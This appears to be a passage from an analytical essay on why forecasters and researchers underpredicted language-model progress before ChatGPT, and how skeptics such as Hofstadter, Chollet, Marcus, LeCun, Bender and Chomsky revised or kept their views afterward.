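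Finally, the superforecasters may have borrowed the experts' doubts. The tournament's teams had to explain their forecasts in writing, and Hadshar quotes many of their explanations. One team wrote that some experts believed deep learning had "fundamental limitations that cannot be solved with scaling compute or data". Another called current research "a dead end for AGI". If a generalist lowered a forecast after reading Marcus or Chollet, theory would have influenced that forecast even if the generalist didn't personally hold the theory.

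It is hard to tell how much borrowing went on. These passages were about general intelligence and AI catastrophes, not MATH or MMLU, and teams gave many other reasons, including that earlier predictions about AI had been too optimistic, that spending on computation couldn't keep growing, that training data might run out, and that wars or recessions might interfere. One team suggested that we might live in a simulation whose operators would not let us build a full AI. Any borrowing had probably happened before the tournament, since Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. But that finding concerns existential threats, and people may change their minds more readily about a benchmark score.

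Even a fair amount of borrowing would explain little of the Olympiad forecast. Suppose that secondhand doubt had cut the superforecasters' probability in half. Without it, they would have said 4.6% instead of 2.3%, which is still hopelessly low. The same goes for the experts. For theory to explain half of the distance between their 8.6% and what happened, they would have had to say about 54% without it:

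share due to theory = (forecast without theory − actual forecast) / (100% − actual forecast) = (54.3 − 8.6) / (100 − 8.6) = 0.5

It is hard to find anyone in 2022 who was that confident. Even on Metaculus, where the crowd predicted AI benchmark results well, the typical forecast in July 2022 was that an AI would win an Olympiad gold in about seven years.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt had started his own forecasting contest a year before the tournament. In mid-2021 he commissioned predictions for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The first results came in on 30 June 2022:

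| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025. Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, also underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid them for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, and the June 2022 result was already around their 75th percentile.

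Of all the forecasting data, this table best supports the view that theory caused the underprediction. Doubts about meaning and reasoning should lower people's forecasts for tests of knowledge and mathematics but not for tests with altered images, and the large errors were in knowledge and mathematics. Forecasts from a 2016 survey of machine-learning experts by Katja Grace of AI Impacts show a similar pattern. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language and programming advanced faster than those experts expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. When Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, the experts thought AI was years away from writing an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

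The pattern has another explanation. Money, data and researchers were pouring into language models, so forecasters who ignored this would have made their biggest mistakes in the same places. MATH also came with a reason for pessimism unrelated to theory. Its creators had noticed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they wrote that if this continued, "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". A forecaster who accepted that observation could have arrived at 12.7% without considering what words mean. The observation was reasonable, since Minerva did use more than scale. It had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its steps and took a majority vote among its answers. The forecasters were wrong about how soon such improvements would come.

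Steinhardt's own case is instructive because his error mostly went away within a year. In 2021 he expected slower progress than the forecasters he had hired, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress still. If he was right about them, experts did worse than generalists that year, as one would expect if theory were holding them back. In July 2022 he published forecasts for the following June:

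| Benchmark | Result in June 2023 | Where it fell in Steinhardt's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.6% | 41st percentile |
| MMLU | 86.4% | 66th percentile |

Both results were close to the middle of what he had predicted. He made the MATH prediction by listing possible sources of improvement, such as bigger models and better chains of thought, and guessing how many points each might add. He later attributed the 18-point gain on MATH to bigger, better-trained models with more data (about 11 points) and training on step-by-step solutions (8 points), minus a point for having less specialized mathematical text. He became accurate after a big surprise and some practice, without needing a new theory of language.

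Steinhardt also noticed that the ranking of experts and generalists had flipped, with the tournament's AI experts now ahead of both the superforecasters and Hypermind. (The tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts partly by whether they were on track.) He thinks some of this was selection, because experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right. But he also points out that his earlier impression of experts came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament asked them for numbers and gave them an incentive to be accurate. If he is right, some of the apparent expert pessimism in 2021 was loose talk. An expert's informal doubts may owe a lot to theory and still have little influence on that expert's numerical forecasts.

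Some forecasting errors had nothing to do with views about AI. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for the MMLU score in June 2023 was about 72.5%. Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Forecasters who had done the same calculation would have had little reason to predict less than 74.2%, whatever they thought of neural networks.

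### What researchers remember expecting

The forecasting data come from people who agreed to give numerical forecasts. Most language researchers never did, so the best record of their expectations is Quanta Magazine's oral history, in which 19 current and former researchers describe the years since 2017. Several remember doubting that transformers or language models would get very far, but their reasons differ.

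The clearest theoretical objection was Ray Mooney's view that the transformer was conceptually the wrong model of language. To expect little of it, he also had to assume that a conceptually wrong model can't perform well, and that assumption proved false. Even in his case, it is not certain that theory caused the doubt. Nazneen Rajani, then his student, was in the reading group that discussed the transformer paper. She remembers his reaction as "Meh", and suggests it may have been because the idea of attention had been around for a while. The students in the room thought the paper looked like a turning point. An experienced researcher who has watched similar ideas come and go may be unimpressed for reasons that have little to do with the theory he would give if asked.

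Thomas McCoy's team dismissed transformers as "a flash in the pan", which sounds more like a judgment about fashion than a theoretical objection. Christopher Potts used logic questions to test a specific hypothesis, that GPT-3 had only memorized the things that impressed people. This was a small, healthy case of theory-driven doubt, since he gave it up when the model passed. But early access to GPT-3 was limited, so many researchers couldn't have run the same test.

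Sam Bowman's account is the most useful for working out causes, because he explains how he dropped the background assumption that progress beyond BERT needed breakthroughs. He often had to check new leaderboard results by hand, and he noticed that more and more of them came from old or simple ideas scaled up, which was information most of his colleagues lacked. He also recalls that the industry researchers working on scaling had never been close to academic language research, and that the two groups weren't talking much. An academic with no theoretical objection to scaling could therefore have missed what was happening in 2020 simply by not knowing those researchers.

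Others describe something closer to a failure of imagination. Tal Linzen says he would never have thought that a language model would follow an instruction typed into it. Christopher Callison-Burch tried his former students' dissertation topics on GPT-3, and it seemed he could reproduce in a month work that had taken a student five years. He was better prepared for ChatGPT after that shock, but he still didn't predict it and doubts that anyone did.

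There was also social pressure. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, read the field's 2022 survey at his first major conference. He remembers that one side trusted scaling to produce general intelligence. He thought this view was "completely crazy" and dismissed the people who held it. A student who does this may be relying on a theory he has absorbed from his teachers or just copying their tone, and he probably couldn't say which.

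Only Mooney and Potts connect a low expectation to an idea about what kind of thing the model was. The others mention fashion, missing information or a lack of imagination, or give no reason. These are people who agreed to talk about having been wrong, so they are not a random sample.

### Other causes

At least four other causes could have produced low forecasts:

- **Ignored growth in computation:** Both groups in the tournament predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025.
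- **Tests that were easier than they looked:** Models could pass some tests, such as the Winograd sentences, without the full ability that people thought the tests required.
- **New training methods:** Few forecasters allowed for improvements such as Minerva's extra mathematical training or, later, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
- **Fear of seeming to hype:** Researchers who had spent years correcting exaggerated headlines had more to lose from a forecast that was too high than from one that was too low.

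Someone who accepted the scaling laws could still forecast far too little progress if they thought nobody would pay for the computation. The experts in the tournament started with much higher estimates of training costs and lowered them during the discussions. On this question, the generalists made the experts more pessimistic.

The causes also overlap. The tests looked hard partly because of bridge premises, so a forecaster misled by the Winograd sentences was also misled by theory. Shares of the blame therefore don't have to add up to 100%.

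Forecasts since 2022 give a rough idea of the error when the old theories have less influence. In Epoch AI's survey on progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 12.6 points too low on simple computer-use tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores forecasts that its author had made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software task AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative. The blog had warned in 2023 that experts were about to be surprised again, so disbelief in scaling is an unlikely explanation, and people underestimate progress for ordinary reasons when it is fast enough.

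Underprediction was not universal, though. A review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy pooled AI questions on Metaculus and found no evidence of bias in either direction. It used the final predictions before each question closed, which are the best-informed ones, so it is weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead. Still, the review and Steinhardt's second round together count against the excuse that nobody could have done better.

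### An estimate

No study measured how much lower the theories pushed anyone's forecasts, so any figure for theory's share has to be a judgment. The 2022 survey of language researchers at least allows a rough calculation. It found correlations of 0.30 and 0.42 between the view that text-only models could understand language and optimism about scaling and AGI. Suppose that dated forecasts would have correlated with the theory about as strongly, that half of the researchers held the theory, and that individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The difference between the two halves would then be:

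2 × 0.30 × 25 = 15 points, or 2 × 0.42 × 25 = 21 points

Since only half of the group held the theory, it would have lowered the whole group's average by 7.5 to 10.5 points.

Theory's share of the error depends on how well a forecaster could have done. For example, if the group gave a 25% chance to something that then happened, its forecast was 75 points below certainty, and theory accounts for 10% to 14% of that gap. But perhaps nobody in 2022 had good grounds for going above 50%. In that case, only 25 points of the error were avoidable, and theory accounts for 30% to 42% of those.

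These numbers are too high if some of the correlation had other causes, as it surely did. But the calculation also leaves out any influence the theory had on researchers who didn't hold it. Bowman's background assumption was widespread, and decades of argument about what networks lack probably helped make it seem obvious.

A reasonable guess is that theory caused between a tenth and a third of language researchers' underprediction in the years before ChatGPT. For the superforecasters, it was probably less than a tenth, because they had other reasons to expect little progress and their forecasts were so low that removing any doubts they took from theory would hardly have changed them. These figures are judgments, and someone who puts more weight on the shared background assumption could defend a figure of up to a half for the researchers. The view that theory caused most of the underprediction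 is harder to defend, because people with no stake in theory made worse predictions.

Theory probably had its largest effect among linguists and academic language researchers between 2018 and 2021, on their informal expectations about whether a model trained on text would ever reason or show common sense. Few of them had to put a number on those expectations, and many had no access to the best model. The effect was probably also larger for distant questions than for near ones. The tournament's teams brought up the fundamental limits of deep learning when they discussed general intelligence, where they had no trend to extrapolate and less besides theory to rely on. When forecasting next year's score on a math benchmark, they had last year's score, and most of their error came from relying on it too heavily.

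## How did the skeptics revise their views after ChatGPT?

Most of the best-known skeptics kept their theories after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but they usually changed their predictions about what models would fail at. Douglas Hofstadter is the clear exception. In June 2022 he denied that GPT-3 had any concepts, but a year later he thought newer models' words had meaning.

| Skeptic | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Change |
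|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | June 2022: GPT-3 has no concepts | June 2023: the models' words have meaning, so some thinking lies behind them | reversal |
| Chollet | 2019: scale can raise test scores without producing intelligence | 2024: o3 is a genuine breakthrough; 2025: pretraining has plateaued | partial |
| Marcus | 2018 and 2022: networks need to work together with symbols | 2026: models that use symbolic tools prove the point | same theory, new target |
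| LeCun | January 2022: text leaves out basic physics | October 2026: language turned out to be easy for machines, but the physical world did not | same theory, narrower claim |
| Bender | 2020: a system trained only on form can't learn meaning | 2025: the turn to chatbots is a dead end | none |
| Chomsky | people have innate knowledge of language | March 2023: ChatGPT can learn impossible languages just as easily, so it tells us little about people | none |

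### When is it fair to change the standard?

A skeptic whose prediction fails will often point to something else that models still can't do. This may be a reasonable correction or just an excuse. One way to tell is to check whether the skeptic stated the new standard before the result that made it necessary. Suppose someone said in 2020 that language models would never do arithmetic or fold laundry, because they have no bodies. If models then learn arithmetic and she says only that they can't fold laundry, she has narrowed her claim to a part that was already on record. If she had never mentioned laundry, nobody could know whether she would have predicted that models would fail at it.

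The date of a standard isn't enough by itself, because a writer who has published fifty standards will nearly always have one that is still unmet. It also matters whether her original reason explains the new pattern of successes and failures. Lacking a body is a good reason for a system to be bad at laundry, but it evidently didn't prevent arithmetic, and she ought to admit that.

### Hofstadter's reversal

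Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how meaning and selves can arise from lifeless parts. In June 2022, The Economist published his doubts about GPT-3 under the title *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked the model nonsensical questions. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, its answer was toast and fruit. It also gave 13 October 2017 as the date when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

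Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that it had no concepts, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He thought most people missed this because they asked questions that public text already answered. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson recalled an email exchange that month in which Hofstadter, Marcus, Ernest Davis and the psychologist Steven Pinker were all more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

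One weakness of the test was that a model that predicts text tends to answer even silly questions, because a page of questions is usually followed by answers. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, people instructed GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, and it often did. But in some runs it gave the same reply to sensible questions about obscure facts, so it may have been mistaking unfamiliar questions for nonsense.

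One participant objected that the instruction also made the test much easier. He guessed that one might expect about one question in 10,000 to be nonsense without a warning, and about one in three with it. Being 80% sure that a question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1. With the warning, the odds start at 1 to 2, so the evidence has to favor nonsense by a factor of 8. Without it, they start at 1 to 9,999, so the factor is about 40,000. A superficial clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence, might be enough with the warning but not without it. So Hofstadter's questions probably did detect a real weakness, but another participant reported that ChatGPT, released less than six months after the article, got them right without any warning.

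Hofstadter announced his change of mind in Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, posted on 29 June 2023. He recalled a program he had written in the 1960s that put random words into grammatical slots. Its sentences could be funny, but he thought they had no meaning because the words didn't track anything. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had argued that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. It now seemed to him that chatbots' words often did this, so he felt he had to "start assigning meaning to the symbols". He reasoned that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the current systems were.

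Hofstadter's revision followed from his original argument. He had published his criterion for meaning in 1979, and when he applied it to better evidence, he accepted that the result went against him. Bender and Koller would reject the criterion itself, since a model's words might track the world only because the people who wrote its training text knew about the world.

He had always believed that minds emerge from trillions of tiny computations, and his theory had never ruled out a computer that could rival a person. But he had expected it to take hundreds of years. Much of what he described as the collapse of his core beliefs was therefore a wrong prediction about timing.

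Hofstadter did abandon one theoretical objection. His account of the self depends on loops, and he told Kim he would never have thought that anything deep could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He took the network's success as a sign that the human mind may be less complex than he had imagined. He may have conceded too much, because although signals travel one way within a single pass, each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, so the whole process contains a loop.

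Hofstadter's reversal may also have been less sudden than it looked. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. Even in the 2022 article, he ended by asking readers not to hold him to his guess that machine consciousness was at least decades away.

### Chollet's partial revision

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. After o3's high score in December 2024, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks, but he kept his doubts about pretraining. A year later, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He called for tests of how well systems infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and pick up skills as efficiently as people do.

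Chollet had published the efficiency standard five years before o3, so this was a legitimate narrowing of his view. The newer versions of his test came after models had started to beat the old one, but they didn't move the standard, because he still counted success on the old version.

The narrower claim was much less useful for predicting what came next. By late 2025 no leading laboratory relied on pretraining alone, so pretraining could have plateaued while the systems built on it kept improving. Within a year, one of those systems was playing his foundation's newest games more efficiently than the median person. The foundation's planned fourth test will call for new ideas, which the 2019 definition doesn't obviously require. Anyone who later said that only systems that pass this test are intelligent would be changing the standard after the fact.

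### Are today's systems neurosymbolic?

Marcus still holds his theory and thinks the AI companies have come around to it. In May 2026 he wrote on X that their use of symbolic tools was "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for thirty years (Marcus, 2026). *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) quotes a 2018 paper in which he suggested combining deep learning, which is good at classifying perceptual input, with symbolic systems, which are good at inference and abstraction. He made the same case in his "wall" essay of March 2022.

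His reasons go back further, to a 2001 book in which he argued that networks needed three things from the symbolic tradition. The first was operations on variables, as in y = 3x + 2, which works for any x. The second was structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" differ in meaning. The third was separate records for individuals and kinds. He warned that without this separation, a network would wrongly apply what is true of a kind to its members. This was a good prediction of one source of language models' false statements.

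Marcus's main evidence from recent systems is that they do better with symbolic tools. Since 2023 OpenAI has let some of its models write Python programs and run them in an interpreter, which follows exact rules. Marcus notes that Geoffrey Hinton had dismissed hybrids in 2018, saying that recent progress had not come from "people putting programs inside". Chollet agrees with Marcus that a language model combined with an interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. When Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its graph of scores on a very hard exam showed diminishing gains from more training but a large jump when the model could use tools. Marcus called the graph one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen, though he noted that the units on its horizontal axis weren't clear.

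In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a more controlled comparison from Tufts University, where Timothy Duggan and colleagues had robots solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the better of two purely neural systems. With four blocks, which it hadn't been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, while both neural systems failed. It also used almost a hundred times less energy. But its designers had built it for this purpose, as Marcus acknowledges, and a symbolic planner should do well on planning puzzles. He calls the hybrid approach a starting point and "not a panacea".

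Other researchers dispute that symbols deserve the credit. In Scientific American, Sutton said that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. In the 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a cognitive scientist who also studies AI accepts that symbolic tools are useful, but traces the idea of using them to the connectionists.

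The essay cites a 1986 chapter in the *Parallel Distributed Processing* books, the founding texts of modern connectionism. According to the chapter, people are naturally good at recognizing patterns and bad at logic, so they write symbols down. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper only has to recall products of single digits and put each one in the right place. With practice, people can do some of these steps in their heads, but imperfectly. On this view, symbols are a tool that an intelligent system uses, and a network that writes a program is doing what connectionists always thought people did.

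There is some evidence that people reason like this. In the essayist's first published experiment, volunteers who had worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, did little better than chance on formal questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also make mistakes, which would be surprising if human reasoning ran on a symbol system that guaranteed valid steps. The essay also cites two Google DeepMind Olympiad systems. The 2024 system reasoned in Lean, needed people to translate the problems, and reached the silver-medal standard. Its 2025 successor reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. This isn't a clean comparison, because the underlying models also improved during that year.

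Marcus and the essayist describe much the same systems, and both quote the same sentence from Marcus's 2018 paper. Marcus quotes it to show that he recommended hybrids, while the essayist quotes it as an example of someone underestimating networks. In that sentence, Marcus assigned perception to the network and inference to symbols. In the systems of 2026, the network chooses what to try, writes the program and interprets the output, and the code interpreter only carries out instructions. Marcus was right that combinations would do better than networks alone, but he underestimated the networks, which now do most of the inference he had assigned to symbols.

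Marcus's 1998 network could copy even numbers but not odd ones. A model that writes and runs a one-line program returning its input can copy any number, and it does so with a symbolic tool, as Marcus would recommend. But to write the program, the network has to produce a rule that holds for every number. In early 2025 Marcus was still telling Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that networks approximate functions without learning them and are "not getting the abstract meaning of anything". That claim is hard to reconcile with networks writing correct general programs.

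His recommendation therefore came early enough to count as a prediction, but he has since weakened the accompanying claim. He used to argue that symbols had to do the reasoning, and he now claims victory if a model has access to them. By that definition nearly every leading system is neurosymbolic, so the label no longer helps anyone predict which systems will fail. The AI systems that reached gold at the Olympiad without a proof checker are evidence against his earlier, stronger claim.

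### Marcus's other standards

Some of Marcus's standards have not changed. In 2014, years before ChatGPT, he proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which an AI watches a movie and explains why the characters act as they do or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could do this reliably with new movies. He later made the task the first item in his offer to Musk.

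Marcus has also praised some recent results. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the solution to the unit distance problem "clearly impressive". He described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the biggest advance since the language model, though he credits its symbolic parts and says it still can't be trusted. He and the logician Vaishak Belle still argue that scaling is not enough. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, they point to large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

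More of Marcus's criticism is now about money. In August 2023 he warned that generative AI might turn out to be a financial "dud", and in November 2026 he saw signs that the bubble was bursting. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) pointed out that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and that profits remained elusive. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also wrote that Anthropic would be lucky to reach a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public. Six days later, it ended its first day of trading valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

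This worry is related to Marcus's theory through reliability, since customers won't pay much for a system that makes things up. But the connection is loose, because a company can also lose money on a product that works, especially if its rivals sell nearly the same thing, which is another of Marcus's points. Anthropic's share price is therefore weak evidence about whether networks can reason, and a crash would be too.

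### LeCun and world models

In May 2022 LeCun mocked Marcus's "wall" essay on Facebook, writing that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. According to Marcus, LeCun turned against language models a few months later and then repeated points he had once dismissed. But LeCun gave his example of the object on the table in January 2022, so he already doubted that text was enough when he wrote the Facebook post.

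He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds what he calls world models. At a conference in July 2026, reported by Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he explained the move and described language models as a dead end. A world model predicts what will happen if a system takes a particular action:

next situation = f(current situation, action)

If a cup is on a table, a good model predicts that pushing the table will move the cup and that yanking the tablecloth may make it fall. A robot could test several actions in the model and carry out only the best. LeCun wants such systems to learn physical laws and cause and effect, which he thinks predicting words doesn't teach well enough.

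In Seoul on 12 October 2026, Yann LeCun said that language had turned out to be easy for machines, unlike the real world. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argued that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said that no robot can do a job without being trained for it and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

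This claim is narrower than the one he made in January 2022. The table example was a question in words, whereas his current examples require a machine to act. He had already proposed world models and compared machines with teenage drivers in a position paper in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, so these standards are not new. Robots have also lagged behind programs that work with text, which fits his original reason fairly well.

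The remark about predictable sequences is less convincing. Each line of a finished proof may look like a natural continuation of the last, but nobody could predict the key step in the Navier–Stokes proof beforehand. The comparison with teenagers is also a little unfair, because they have spent sixteen years moving around in the world before their first driving lesson. A network may also learn a world model that nobody designed, as the transformer trained on Othello moves did on a small scale. The main disagreement is whether a network can learn a model of physical settings such as kitchens and streets in the same way.

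LeCun and Marcus now agree that language models alone are not enough, but they recommend different remedies. Both expect language models to fail in the physical world, so such a failure can't show which of them is right. It would be more informative if a robot with a learned world model and no hand-written symbols did household jobs that other robots couldn't.

### Bender and Chomsky

Bender held the same position in 2025 as in 2020. She told Quanta Magazine that she had seen an enormous shift toward doing everything with chatbots, which she called "synthetic text-extruding machines", and that she believed the shift was "a dead end". Whether this follows from the octopus argument depends on what she meant by "dead end". If she meant that chatbots won't help linguists understand language, or won't understand it themselves, the claim fits her definition of meaning and no test score can refute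 it. If she meant that chatbots will soon stop getting better at useful tasks, the argument needs another premise linking understanding to performance, and the results of 2026 count heavily against such a premise.

She hasn't changed her standard for performance, because the main argument never included one. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, gave the magazine a view that is more open to evidence. Rogers isn't worried about the future of language research, because she doesn't think the problem has been solved.

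Chomsky's article in The New York Times came out just over three months after ChatGPT, so the launch evidently hadn't changed his mind. The article predates reasoning models, so it doesn't show what he would make of them. He had little reason to revise his theory, though. His complaint about impossible languages concerned what models can tell us about people, and a better chatbot wouldn't resolve it. His theory of human grammar also didn't depend on the article's incorrect prediction about how chatbots would read a sentence.

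### People who changed their minds quietly

This group of skeptics is small and unusual. Marcus writes a newsletter, LeCun runs a company built on his view, and reporters regularly ask all of them what they think. A linguist who expected little from language models in 2021 and a lot in 2024 had no particular reason to announce the change of mind. Ray Mooney and Christopher Potts said they had been surprised, but only when a journalist asked.

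Researchers changed their work much faster than their stated views. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems people were working on disappeared "in a day". At a conference a week after ChatGPT's release, someone asked whether the field would ever hold another. A year later, Liam Dugan found the same conference full of work on prompting and evaluating language models.

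Researchers who change topics haven't necessarily changed their minds. Rogers remembers working on BERT as a young researcher because that was what the field was doing, and she didn't feel entitled to say it was wrong. Ellie Pavlick studies language models because she sees no way to understand language without explaining what they do, a reason a skeptic could also give. Some people also stopped criticizing the models without changing their minds. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, got emotional reactions to a 2023 paper about how badly GPT models multiplied larger numbers. She still thinks it is important to study what models can't do, but she didn't want to be a permanent naysayer and has been thinking about other problems.

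Some supporters of scaling have also changed their views. In 2022 many expected bigger models and more data to be enough. Their companies now add reinforcement learning, program interpreters and proof checkers, usually without mentioning the change of plan. Marcus complained in May 2026 that people would soon forget they had ever argued against such tools. The record supports him on this point, though he has a financial and personal interest in being remembered as right.
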